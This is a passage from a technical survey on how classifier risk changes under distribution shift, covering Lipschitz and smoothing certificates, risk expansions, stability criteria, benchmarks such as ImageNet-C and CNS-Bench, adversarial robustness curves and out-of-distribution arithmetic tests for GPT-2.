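The guarantee assumes that the shift changes the inputs but not their true labels, and that the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted data is at most ε. It also needs a function ψ such that, for any two inputs at distance d, the probability of any event differs by at most ψ(d) between their distributions of variants. If ψ is increasing and concave (it never gets steeper), the accuracy of the randomised model changes by at most ψ(ε).

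The proof again pairs original with shifted examples. If the two examples in a pair are a distance d apart, their chances of a correct answer differ by at most ψ(d). The average distance is ε and ψ is concave, so the average of ψ(d) over all pairs is at most ψ(ε). With ψ(d) = L·d, this would be the Kantorovich–Rubinstein argument.

If the system adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, then

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

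which is about 0.4ε/σ for small shifts. The amount of noise now plays the part of the Lipschitz constant, and the network does not enter the formula.

The thermometer example gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by randomising. B's prediction counts as correct if it is within 1 unit of the room's temperature, and the randomised version of B adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the reading.

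| Drift t | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of randomised B | Guaranteed accuracy of randomised B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The noise makes B less accurate at all three drifts. Its only benefit is the guarantee, which is of little use here because B is simple enough to analyse directly. For a deep network, this kind of guarantee may be the only one available.

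Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with shifts in colour balance, hue, and brightness and saturation. They randomised the settings of these transformations instead of adding noise to pixels. This requires that applying a transformation twice give the same result as applying it once with the two settings added together. The distance between two pictures is the smallest setting that turns one into the other, or infinite if no setting does.

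In the colour experiment, a shift of size 1 could double the red intensities relative to green and blue. In one comparison the noise had a standard deviation of 10 on this scale, so by the formula an average shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. For brightness and saturation, the random settings were drawn evenly from a range of width 12, which limits the loss to 8.3 points. The guaranteed accuracy of the randomised models was often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network under random shifts. Computing a certificate with 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples takes about 25 seconds.

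Two of the certificates stay the same however large the shift is. For hue, the system rotates all the colours of a picture by a random angle drawn from the full circle. A picture whose hue has shifted then yields the same distribution of variants as the original, so ψ is 0 and the guaranteed accuracy stays at 87.9%. For colour balance, the system keeps one randomly chosen colour channel, rescales it and discards the other two, and the guaranteed accuracy is 87.1%. Both systems resemble predictor A, whose risk curve is flat because it ignores the input that drifts.

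These guarantees concern average accuracy, so individual predictions can still change. They also require a distance that suits the shift. Kumar and colleagues note that their fixed distance functions may not suit more complicated changes, and they leave shifts in weather, facial expressions and user preferences to future work.

### Estimated constants in TRACE

Another way to handle the constant is to estimate it. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) considers an organisation that replaces a model with one trained on newer, shifted data. For example, a hospital might retrain an imaging model on another hospital's scans and want to know whether it still works for its own patients. TRACE bounds the change in risk on the original data by a sum of four terms. Two are the gaps, one for each model, between risk on the model's training sample and risk on new data from the same distribution.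 The third measures how much the two models' outputs differ. The fourth is a shift penalty, which multiplies the Wasserstein distance between old and new inputs by Lipschitz factors for both models. TRACE therefore needs some data from the shifted distribution, unlike the other methods discussed here.

Only some of the constants in the bound are proven. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the factor that relates the loss to the model's outputs is provably at most √2. But the two factors that relate the loss to the inputs are estimates. For each model, Anjidani and colleagues measure the gradient of the loss at held-out examples and take the 99th percentile of its size. About 1% of those examples have larger gradients, and the loss may be steeper still between examples. The bound they compute is therefore guaranteed only if the estimates are at least as large as the true constants.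 Another factor, which converts distances between a network's internal features into distances between inputs, is 1 by default.

An estimated constant can give a limit that is too low, as it does for predictor B, although B's squared loss violates TRACE's requirement of a bounded loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the reading has the same size as the residual. At t = 0 the 99th percentile of the gradient's size is 1.82, so the estimated limit on the rise in risk is 1.82t. The actual rise is t²/4, which exceeds the limit once t passes 7.3.

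The proof also has a gap, because it holds the outcome fixed while the input moves. TRACE is meant for covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not, so outcomes move with inputs. For example, if Y equals X, a model that always predicts 0 can have a large error that the bound misses. With the outcome held fixed, the model's loss does not depend on the input, so its Lipschitz factor and shift penalty are both 0. But if X moves from values near 0 to values near 3, the model's mean absolute error rises from about 0 to about 3. The drifting thermometer avoids this problem because the drift leaves each room's temperature unchanged.

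In the experiments the bound was loose. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, a strong twist changed the risk by 0.33, while the bound was 21.5. A mild twist changed the risk by 0.012, and the bound was 0.81. The Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate, because its sampling error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions would take 1,024 times as many examples.

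A loose bound can still rank models well. Anjidani and colleagues tested 20 candidate replacements for an image classifier, and a score built from TRACE had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm each candidate did on the original data. However, the distance term was nearly the same for all 20, so almost all of the ranking came from how much each candidate's outputs had changed. The result is good evidence for monitoring output changes, but it hardly tests the product of Lipschitz factor and distance.

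### Derivatives of the risk from data at t = 0

Such bounds cover every shift up to a given size. A tester who knows which mechanism will shift may be able to estimate the risk curve itself. Thams and colleagues show how to use unshifted data to compute the two derivatives in their second-order expansion of the risk near t = 0, described earlier.

Let W be the variable whose mechanism shifts, and Z the variables it depends on. In the laboratory example, W is whether a doctor orders a test, and Z is the patient's age and disease. The distribution of W given Z has to belong to an exponential family, which includes normal and Poisson distributions and any distribution of a binary variable. The shift adds t to the family's natural parameter, which for a binary variable is the log-odds and for a normal variable with variance 1 is the mean. In these two cases the formulas are

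R′(0) = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)]

R″(0) = E[cov(ℓ, (W − E[W|Z])² | Z)].

We can check them by writing the shifted risk as a weighted average over unshifted data, R(t) = E[w_t · ℓ], where the weight w_t is the probability of an example at intensity t divided by its probability at 0. The part of W that Z does not predict is ε = W − E[W|Z]. For an exponential family, the first derivative of w_t at t = 0 is ε, and the second is ε² minus the variance of W given Z. Multiplying each derivative by the loss and averaging gives the two covariances.

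For the thermometer, W is the reading X2 and Z is the temperature Y, so ε is the thermometer's random error u. B's loss at t = 0 is (e − u)²/4. The first derivative is

R′(0) = E[(e − u)² u]/4 = 0,

since every term contains an odd power of e or u and averages zero. For the second derivative, only the u² part of the squared residual contributes:

R″(0) = E[(e − u)² (u² − 1)]/4 = (E[u⁴] − E[u²])/4 = (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2.

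These are the derivatives of B's known risk curve, 0.5 + t²/4, and computing them required no drifted data. Predictor A's loss is e², which is unrelated to u, so both derivatives are 0 and its curve is flat.

The method works because thermometers that read a little high or low by chance provide a small natural experiment on drift. The tester must know the true temperatures of the test rooms at t = 0, and the future drift must affect the reading in the assumed way.

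Instead of using derivatives, the tester can use the weights w_t directly, a method called importance sampling. Its estimates are correct on average at every t, but for strong shifts a few examples carry almost all the weight. The table gives standard errors for both methods with 1,000 undrifted rooms, assuming the tester knows how the thermometer behaves at t = 0.

| Drift t | True risk of B | Standard error, expansion | Standard error, importance sampling |
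|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.39 | 30 |

Thams and colleagues derive the same pattern in a similar example, where the expansion's variance grows like t⁴ and importance sampling's variance grows roughly like exp(t²).

### A test on generated faces

The largest experiment in that work concerns a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. The researchers used an image generator, trained on photographs of celebrities, that lets the user set attributes such as baldness and lipstick. They could therefore change how often each attribute occurred in each group, generate new pictures and measure the true effect. The shifts had 31 parameters, each changing the log-odds of one attribute in one group, and the Euclidean norm of the parameter vector could be at most 2.

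They used only unshifted data to search for the shift that would reduce accuracy most, once with the expansion and once with importance sampling. They repeated both searches with 100 new validation samples.

| | Expansion | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy under the shift it found | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| True accuracy under the shift it found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
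| Average time per search | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The expansion found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 samples, and its prediction was much closer to the truth. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers used both to evaluate the shift found by the expansion. Importance sampling therefore did worse because of its search, which seems to have picked shifts that looked harmful because of noise. The steepest of many noisy secants is misleading for the same reason.

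The shift they examined in detail lowered the share of bald men among the young from 38% to 21% and raised the share of bald women among the old from 5% to 11%. It reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size, so testing only random shifts would have underestimated the harm a shift of that size could do. When the size of the shift was limited to 8, accuracy fell by an average of 23%. These figures are for generated faces, and the classifier's errors on real photographs may respond differently.

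### Where the expansion fails

A quadratic formula cannot follow a curve that bends differently further out. With absolute loss, the expansion of B's risk is 0.56 + 0.14t². At t = 2 it gives 1.13, close to the true 1.05, but at t = 4 it gives 2.82 when the true value is 2.00. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound allows at most 2.56 there. The expansion breaks that limit from about t = 3.5, so a tester who computes both would notice that the expansion had failed. (The reverse does not hold, since an expansion that stays within the bound may still be wrong.)

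Underestimating the shifted risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The expansion underestimated it in one simulation by Thams and colleagues, where the data depended on both the shifted variables and their squares. In a simulation of the laboratory example, the loss fell slightly when doctors ordered a few more tests and rose when they ordered many more. Ordering fewer tests raised the loss more than ordering more did. The quadratic formula was accurate for small changes but less accurate for larger ones. Importance sampling stayed very close to the true loss because the shifted variable was binary, but it became extremely noisy when the patients' average age shifted instead. It therefore seems sensible to try importance sampling first for binary variables and the expansion first for continuous ones.

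Thams and colleagues also prove that, for a shift in one variable, the error of the expansion is at most t²/2 times the largest change in the second covariance between intensities 0 and t. For B with squared loss, that covariance is 1/2 at every intensity, so the expansion is exact. In general, though, the bound depends on covariances under the shifted distributions, which the tester cannot compute from unshifted data without knowing more about the model and the data. The expansion therefore gives an estimate rather than a certificate like that of Kumar and colleagues.

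The tester also has to observe the shifting variable. The face experiment could handle a change in how many people are bald, but the method does not extend directly to a change in how bald people look in pictures. If the real shift is a kind the tester did not specify, the model may perform far worse than the estimated worst case.

### The smallest shift that does a given amount of harm

Like the failure point, the stability criterion of Blanchet and colleagues measures the smallest shift that raises the risk to a limit c. Its value depends on what each change to the data costs. In their main version, the cost of changing one example is

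θ₁ · w · (distance moved)² + θ₂ · (w log w − w + 1),

where w is the example's new weight, which starts at 1. The first term charges for data corruption, meaning changes to the inputs, and the second for reweighting, which makes some kinds of example more common. Changing the true outcome costs an infinite amount. If θ₁ is infinite, only reweighting is possible, and if θ₂ is infinite, only corruption is. In the experiments 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ is always 5, so making one kind of change cheaper makes the other more expensive.

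The choice can reverse a comparison between models. The table shows, for each predictor, the smallest shift that raises the mean squared error to 1.5.

| Kind of shift | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Same drift in every thermometer | never | 2 |
| Separate change to each thermometer reading (root mean square) | never | 1.04 |
| Reweighting of rooms (average of w log w) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A withstands any change to the thermometers but is much less stable than B under reweighting. Its risk starts at 1, and a moderate increase in the share of rooms with unusual heat loss raises it to 1.5. B uses the thermometer to correct for such rooms, so the mix of rooms has to change much more to raise its risk to 1.5.

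Searching over all possible distributions sounds intractable, but Blanchet and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to a search over a single number h ≥ 0. The criterion is the largest value of

h · c − θ₂ · log E[exp(m_h/θ₂)].

Here each example's m_h is the largest value of h · loss − θ₁ · (distance moved)² over all changes to its inputs. The solution also identifies the most harmful data. Each example moves to the point where this expression is largest and gets a weight proportional to exp(m_h/θ₂), so examples that a small move can make very wrong count most.

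For a neural network, m_h is hard to find, so the researchers approximate it by changing the inputs step by step in the direction that raises the loss. If this search misses the worst change, the estimate of m_h is too small and the criterion comes out too large, which makes the model appear more stable than it is. The result is therefore not a guarantee for deep networks.

In a demonstration with 200 points in two classes, reweighting alone put large weights on a few points near the class boundary. Corruption alone moved many points a long way. Allowing both gave a more moderate mixture. In tests on real data, the estimates became noisier as the penalty on corruption increased, and the researchers attribute this mainly to the random choice of evaluation sample.

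They also used a version that allows only one input variable to change at a time, to find which variables a model is most sensitive to. They evaluated a logistic regression and a small neural network that predicted whether Californians earned more than 50,000 dollars, using data on 2,000 people. For both models, the five variables with the greatest sensitivity included one that marks people as American Indian. In a separate check, the network was right for 82% of people overall but only 72% in the racial group where it did worst. The two findings are consistent, but the criterion measures how easily changes to a variable produce errors, not whether the model is less accurate for the people that variable describes.

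### The worst subpopulation

A related method by Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) finds the highest risk possible under a fixed amount of reweighting. The user chooses a fraction, such as 20%, and the method finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss. In the conditional form that Thams and colleagues discuss, only one mechanism may change. For example, if only the testing policy may shift, the subpopulation contains the chosen fraction of the healthy patients and the same fraction of the sick ones, so disease prevalence stays the same.

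For the thermometer, the conditional form would keep the distribution of temperatures fixed and select the most harmful readings at each temperature. A's risk stays at 1, because the reading gives no further information about A's error once the temperature is known. B's risk rises. Among rooms with a temperature of 0, for example, the worst 20% of readings raise it from 0.38 to 0.94. Like the drift experiment, this shows that B is the predictor that depends on the thermometer, but it does not require the user to describe the drift.

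The fraction is hard to choose, because one that seems cautious can still allow an extreme shift. In a simulated hospital from Thams and colleagues, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones, so test status is misleading for 27% of each group (the healthy patients who are tested and the sick ones who are not). If the user asks for the worst 20%, the method can fill the whole subpopulation with these patients. The result is again a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

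Thams and colleagues avoid this by bounding how much the testing mechanism can change. If the log-odds of a test may change by at most 2, the share of healthy patients who are tested can rise from 27% to 73% but not to 100%. A user who still finds this implausible can tighten the limit, or restrict how differently the policy may change for healthy and sick patients. This requires more knowledge of the mechanism, but a doctor could check the assumption.

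### Overlap between old and new data

The methods also differ in whether they can deal with inputs that never occur in the original data.

| Method | Covers inputs outside the original range? | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Kantorovich–Rubinstein bound | yes | a Lipschitz constant and a Wasserstein distance |
| Certificate of Kumar and colleagues | yes, if the chosen transformation can produce them | a Wasserstein distance and a noise level |
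| Expansion and importance sampling of Thams and colleagues | no | the mechanism that shifts |
| Stability criterion of Blanchet and colleagues, corruption only | yes | a risk limit and a measure of distance |
| The same criterion, reweighting only | no | a risk limit |
| Worst subpopulation | no | a subpopulation size |

Reweighting can only change how common existing kinds of example are. Suppose the thermometers had no random error, so that the reading at t = 0 always equalled the temperature. No undrifted room would then resemble a drifted one, so no weights could imitate a drift. The Wasserstein distance would still equal t, because it measures how far the readings move, even when the two distributions share no values.

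Even when the distributions overlap in theory, a sample may contain almost no examples from the region where most of the shifted data lie. A drift of 3 centres the thermometer errors on 3, but among 1,000 undrifted thermometers only one or two have an error above 3. This is why importance sampling had a standard error of 30 at this drift. If the random error had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, a drift of 0.3 would cause the same shortage. Drift is therefore harder to study from undrifted data when the instruments are precise, and the tester has to rely on distance-based bounds or add the drift artificially.

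## Experiments with graded changes to images and text

A program can add snow or blur to the same photograph at any strength, which makes images convenient for measuring risk curves. Most of these experiments use the share of wrong answers as the loss instead of the squared residual. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) standardized such tests with ImageNet-C, and later benchmarks still use its scores.

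### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with the validation photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They applied 15 corruptions, from camera noise and motion blur to frost and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Developers may not train a classifier on any of the 75 resulting versions, because the aim is to measure how well it handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

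Let E_s be the share of pictures that a classifier gets wrong at severity s. Its score for one type of corruption is

corruption error = Σ E_s / Σ E_s(AlexNet),

with both sums running from s = 1 to 5. AlexNet, a network from 2012, serves as the yardstick. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, and dividing by AlexNet's errors makes the scores for the two comparable. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions.

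A classifier that is more accurate on clean photographs can score better even if corruption costs it just as much. The second score therefore subtracts the clean error E₀:

relative corruption error = Σ (E_s − E₀) / Σ (E_s(AlexNet) − E₀(AlexNet)).

This is a ratio of performance gaps, each added up over the five severities.

| Network | Error on clean photographs | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
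| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% |

ResNet's mean corruption error was considerably better than AlexNet's, but its relative score was slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich interpreted this inconsistently, writing in a caption that robustness in itself had declined and in the main text that it had barely changed. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which replaced their earlier paper a year later, reports "negligible changes".

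The two scores can disagree. Suppose AlexNet gets 80% of pictures wrong on average over the five severities of some corruption, and ResNet-50's corruption error is 76.7%. ResNet-50 is then wrong on 61.4% of the pictures. Its error has risen by 37.5 percentage points from the clean level and AlexNet's by only 36.5, so ResNet-50's relative score is 103%. But AlexNet's error can rise by at most 56.5 points before every answer is wrong, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. The relative score therefore tends to favor weak classifiers, especially at high severities.

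Clean accuracy does not explain all the differences in mean corruption error between networks. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but has a lower mean corruption error. ResNeXt-50's clean error is one point lower than ResNet-50's, while its mean corruption error is 8.5 points lower.

Both scores add up the errors across severities, so they don't show the shape of the curve. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 20% of clean pictures. Across the five severities, the first has errors of 28, 34, 40, 46 and 52%, and the second has errors of 20, 20, 20, 70 and 70%. Both sets sum to 200, so the classifiers get identical scores, even though the first's error rises steadily and the second's jumps between the third and fourth severities. The second is better for mild corruption and the first for severe corruption.

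In the thermometer example, with predictor A as the baseline and drifts of 1, 2 and 3, B's score is (0.75 + 1.5 + 2.75)/3, or 1.67. This average hides B's better performance at a drift of 1. The relative score is undefined because A's risk never rises, which makes the denominator zero. More generally, a relative score becomes unstable when the shift hardly affects the baseline.

Averaging error over many types of corruption reveals when a remedy helps with only one of them. When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from images before passing them to ResNet-50, the model's mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think the noise removal slightly blurred images that contained no noise. They also warn that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

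### Shifts from an image generator

ImageNet-C alters finished photographs, but real snow also settles on objects and changes their surroundings. For CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues had the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 draw the scene at each intensity. They control the intensity through adapters, which are small sets of numbers added to the generator's weights. If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for a snow adapter, the generator runs with the weights

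θ + s · Δ,

where s is the shift intensity. During training the adapter learns the difference between two descriptions, such as "dog" and "dog in heavy snow". At s = 0 the generator draws an ordinary dog, and as s grows the scene becomes snowier. Each combination of class and shift has its own adapter.

The generator turns random noise into a picture over many steps, and the early steps largely determine the layout. The researchers use the adapter only in the last 75% of the steps, so the object mostly keeps its position and outline while its appearance changes.

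The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Six shifts are kinds of weather or dirty air, such as fog and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoons, paintings and tattoos. The benchmark has 192,168 images, with 32,028 at each of six intensities, including s = 0.

Even at s = 0, a generated picture differs from a photograph. A ResNet-50 recognised 68% of the generator's ordinary pictures, and 74% after the researchers tuned the generator's internal description of each class to ImageNet. The second figure is close to the 76% that ResNet-50 scores on real photographs in ImageNet-C, but the classes differ, and even equal accuracy would not prove that the pictures are alike.

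The filter for pictures that no longer show their class affects the shape of the curve. If these spoiled pictures stay in, accuracy appears to fall faster than it really does. Discarding difficult but valid pictures makes the fall look too slow. An earlier method, which compares each picture with a text description of its class, discarded too many valid pictures. On pictures labelled by hand, it caught 90% of the spoiled ones but also threw out 36% of the valid ones.

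Dünkel and colleagues instead run four checks on each picture. Two compare it with text, and two compare it with the version at s = 0. They remove any picture that fails two checks. This removes 88% of spoiled pictures but only 12% of valid ones, and the resulting accuracy curve for ResNet-50 is close to the one from hand-labelled pictures. Based on a user study, an estimated 1% of the pictures left in the benchmark are spoiled.

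Five of the more than 40 classifiers were similar in size and trained on the same labelled photographs. Their average relative corruption errors, computed as in ImageNet-C, ranged from 0.574 for VMamba, a recent design, to 0.926 for ViT, a standard vision transformer. But under the painting style, ViT lost less accuracy than the others at low intensity and more at high intensity. Under the cartoon style, the order of the five classifiers was the same at every intensity.

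Some of the smaller changes in rank may be noise. The researchers count two classifiers as tied if their one-standard-error intervals overlap. If the two estimates were independent and had equal standard errors, this rule would rank one of two equally good classifiers above the other about 16% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because classifiers tested on the same pictures tend to make some of the same errors.

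Training affected scores at least as much as design did. DeiT3, a transformer trained with a newer procedure, scored 0.610. Training ViT on unlabelled pictures first, without changing its structure, lowered its score from 0.926 to between 0.636 and 0.732, depending on the method. Larger networks also tended to score better, partly because they are more accurate to begin with.

### Gradual and abrupt failure

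Under snow, failures accumulated gradually as s increased. Under the cartoon style, most failures occurred around s = 1.5. Under the painting style, DeiT3 failed gradually, while ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had a sharp rise in failures at s = 1.5.

Part of the cartoon result may be due to ImageNet's classes, which include "comic book". Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers switch to that label once a picture looks enough like a drawing. The benchmark counts this as an error, although a cartoon of a dog could well come from a comic book. If this explanation is right, the jump in errors comes more from a second plausible label than from a sudden loss of information about the dog.

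The step between tested intensities also limits how precisely a failure can be located. A picture that first fails at s = 1.5 may have started failing anywhere after the previous tested value, so a cluster of first failures at 1.5 could come from failures spread over the whole step. The unit of s is also arbitrary, because s multiplies a different adapter for each shift. A cartoon adapter that changes the picture mainly between 1 and 1.5 would make any classifier's failure look abrupt on this scale.

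The task affects the curve too. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish only ten kinds of object and tested it on generated weather. Its accuracy stayed near 95% up to s = 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, and fog reduced it most. The model did worse on real photographs of bad weather than at any generated intensity. The researchers attribute this to other differences in the photographs, such as image quality and size, so the comparison can't be used to determine which generated intensity corresponds to real fog.

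They also caution that the adapters inherit biases from the generator's training data. For instance, if pictures of dogs in snow usually have forests behind them, a snow adapter may also add trees, and the trees rather than the snow may cause a classifier to fail. Fixing the random seed does not remove this confounding.

### Worst-case changes

An attacker chooses a change because it causes an error, whereas natural shifts such as snow occur regardless of the classifier. An adversarial robustness curve shows, for each size ε, the share of examples for which at least one change of size ε or less produces a wrong answer. This share can never fall as ε grows, because every change available at a small size is still available at a larger one. Under snow or drift, a wrong answer can become right again as the shift intensifies.

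Worst-case changes can have a much larger effect than other changes. Göpfert and colleagues plot curves for an example by Tsipras and colleagues, where the task is to predict a label y that is either 1 or −1. One input equals y with probability p. Each of d further inputs is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, so it contains a little information about y. One classifier uses only the first input. A second classifier takes the sign of the average of the other inputs.

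Suppose p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.1 and has the wrong sign 0.1% of the time, so the averaging classifier is far more accurate than the first classifier, which is wrong 5% of the time. If every input changes by ε, the first classifier's error stays at 5% as long as ε is below 1, because no such change can turn 1 into a negative number. The averaging classifier's error depends on the directions of the changes.

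| Size ε | Every input moves against the label | Every input drifts down | Each input moves up or down at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.5% |

The first column gives the worst-case error, Φ((ε − η)√d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This error reaches the first classifier's 5% at ε = 0.14. A common drift adds about half as much error, because it affects only the examples with y = 1. Random changes largely cancel in the average, so the averaging classifier remains the better choice.

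Good results under random noise are therefore no evidence of safety against an attacker. A model that fails under attack may still withstand ordinary disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already learned to bypass still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations.

Real classifiers also produce curves of very different shapes. Risse and colleagues compared five classifiers of small images, allowing the attacker to change each colour value by up to 1, 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. The table shows results for three of them.

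| Training | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| On attacked pictures | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| With a loss designed for robustness | 43% | 57% | 73% |

The ordinary classifier fails almost completely by the second size. The error of the classifier trained on attacked pictures rises by 10 points per step between the first two sizes and by 6 points per step after that. The error of the classifier trained with the robust loss rises almost linearly, by 4.7 and then 4 points per step. The error curves of these last two classifiers cross between 1/255 and 4/255.

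Training a model to withstand changes up to a given size can alter the slope of its error curve near that size. Risse and colleagues examined models of handwritten digits and of clothing that their developers had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1. Both error curves change slope at around 0.1, possibly because training had pushed the decision boundary just past the required distance, so that many examples withstood changes of 0.1 but failed at slightly larger ones. Testing such models only at 0.1 would overstate how well they withstand larger changes.

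An abrupt curve can, however, result from the distance measure rather than the classifier. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at equal root-sum-of-squares distance, and the curve for these points jumps from zero to one under that measure but rises in several steps under the other two.

### Searching for the smallest harmful change

Finding the smallest change that fools a deep network is usually infeasible, so researchers run attacks that search for one. A harmful change may exist even if an attack fails to find it, so measured error is only a lower bound on worst-case error.

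AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, tests one size of change at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attacks that search for the smallest change to each picture that makes the model fail. The researchers keep the smallest change found by any attack in a large pool, which gives an estimated failure point for each picture. Together, these points give the whole curve of error rate against size of change.

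Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they assemble combinations of attacks that need less. They start with an empty combination and repeatedly give more computation to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per query, where a query is a forward or backward pass through the network. They built the combinations on 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others.

The resulting curves were very close to those of the full pool. With 12,000 queries, a combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test classifiers when size was measured as the sum of the changes, on 12 when it was the root of the sum of squares, and on 10 when it was the largest single change. Under the last measure, both methods scored above 98% of the possible maximum on every test classifier, so the gain was small. That maximum is defined by the pool, so the scores don't measure how much a stronger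 attack from outside the pool would find.

Scionis and colleagues confirmed on a larger scale that the choice of size affects rankings. They varied the size of the change and ranked classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Under the root-sum-of-squares measure, 17 of 20 classifiers of small images moved at least five places in the ranking. Under the largest-change measure, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two. However, they report only one pair of accuracy curves under the largest-change measure that crosses above the size used in the public ranking, so most of the reordering under that measure presumably happens at smaller sizes.

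As a remedy, they propose ranking classifiers by the area under the accuracy curve. They divide this area by that of an imaginary best classifier, which withstands as large a change to each picture as any of the real ones did. Since the divisor is the same for every classifier, it does not affect the order. The user no longer has to choose one size of change, but the area, like the average height of a risk curve, can hide the fact that two curves cross. It also includes every size up to the point where the imaginary classifier fails completely, and some of these changes may be large enough to alter what a picture shows.

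### People and artificial networks

People also make more errors as pictures deteriorate, so human performance is another standard for judging whether a network's accuracy falls unusually abruptly. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compares human answers with those of 18 networks and several specially trained variants. The human data came from about 168,000 trials in two earlier collections. People and networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, and the pictures were altered using 12 families of changes, including blur, noise and reduced contrast.

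The researchers started from confusions between categories rather than from accuracy curves. For each person or network, they counted how often each category was mistaken for each of the others, and from the pattern they inferred the penalty that the system assigns to each confusion. They then computed a rate–distortion curve, which shows the least information that the answers must carry about the true category to keep the average penalty at a given level. The area under the curve summarises how well the system balances information against errors, and the curvature measures how much the slope varies along the curve.

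GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19, older networks with standard training, were within two percentage points of human accuracy, but their rate–distortion curves had 2.1 to 2.3 times the human curvature. Vision transformers as a group did not differ significantly from people in curvature. Networks trained on many kinds of noise were 18 percentage points more accurate than people and had about 0.7 times the human curvature.

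These differences are between rate–distortion curves, not risk curves, so they do not establish that human accuracy declines more smoothly. To test separately whether the area score is related to this smoothness, Caglar and colleagues computed an index for each pair of system and experiment. The index is zero when accuracy falls in a straight line and larger when it collapses abruptly. Across 285 pairs, accuracy tended to decline more smoothly for systems with a larger area score (the rank correlation between the score and the index was −0.41).

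The association also held when the researchers compared systems within the same experiment, so it does not merely reflect differences between types of distortion. But it is moderate, with a squared correlation of 0.17, which leaves most of the variation in abruptness unexplained. The same systems also appear in many of the 285 pairs, so the pairs provide less information than 285 independent pairs would.

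Curvature was a poor general guide to abruptness. Its correlation with the index was 0.38 over all pairs, but the association was not statistically significant within experiments. Systems with more curvature declined more abruptly under noise and blur, but more smoothly under changes to contrast and phase (the arrangement of an image's wave patterns). This reversal depends on how one groups the distortions, which is not clear-cut. Caglar and colleagues group phase scrambling with contrast in this analysis, but elsewhere they describe it as a kind of noise.

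### Graded distance from a language model's training tasks

A small change is harder to define for a language model, because replacing one word can alter the meaning of a whole question. *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (Wang, Chang and Wu, 2025) avoids this problem by using arithmetic tasks, which can be shifted away from the training data by a known amount. Its hidden-rule experiments use GPT-2, a small language model by current standards.

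In the first task, the model reads four numbers, predicts their average and then predicts the square of the average. The training numbers lie between 0 and 10 and have a fractional part below 0.5, such as 3.2. The test numbers have a fractional part of 0.5 or more, such as 3.7, and come from six ranges, the first from 0 to 10 and the last from 5 to 15. During training the model receives the correct average before it predicts the square, but during testing it uses its own prediction of the average.

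The squared error of the final answer rose as the range moved up. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shift and to errors that build up from one step to the next. But part of the rise comes from the size of the answers, since the typical correct answer grows from about 30 to about 107 over these ranges. If the model were always wrong by the same percentage, its mean squared error would still be about 11 times as large in the last range as in the first. Measuring error relative to the correct answer would separate this effect from a real loss of skill.

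In the second task, the model must infer a hidden rule from worked examples in its prompt. A rule consists of three numbers, each −2, −1, 1 or 2, so there are 64 rules. The first number is added to a random starting value, and the result is halved if it is negative. The same step is then repeated on the result with the second number, and again with the third. With the rule (−2, 1, 2) and a starting value of 0.048, the sequence is −0.976, 0.024, 2.024. The model receives and predicts these numbers directly instead of words. The researchers describe prompts with two worked examples, but the settings they list give 20.

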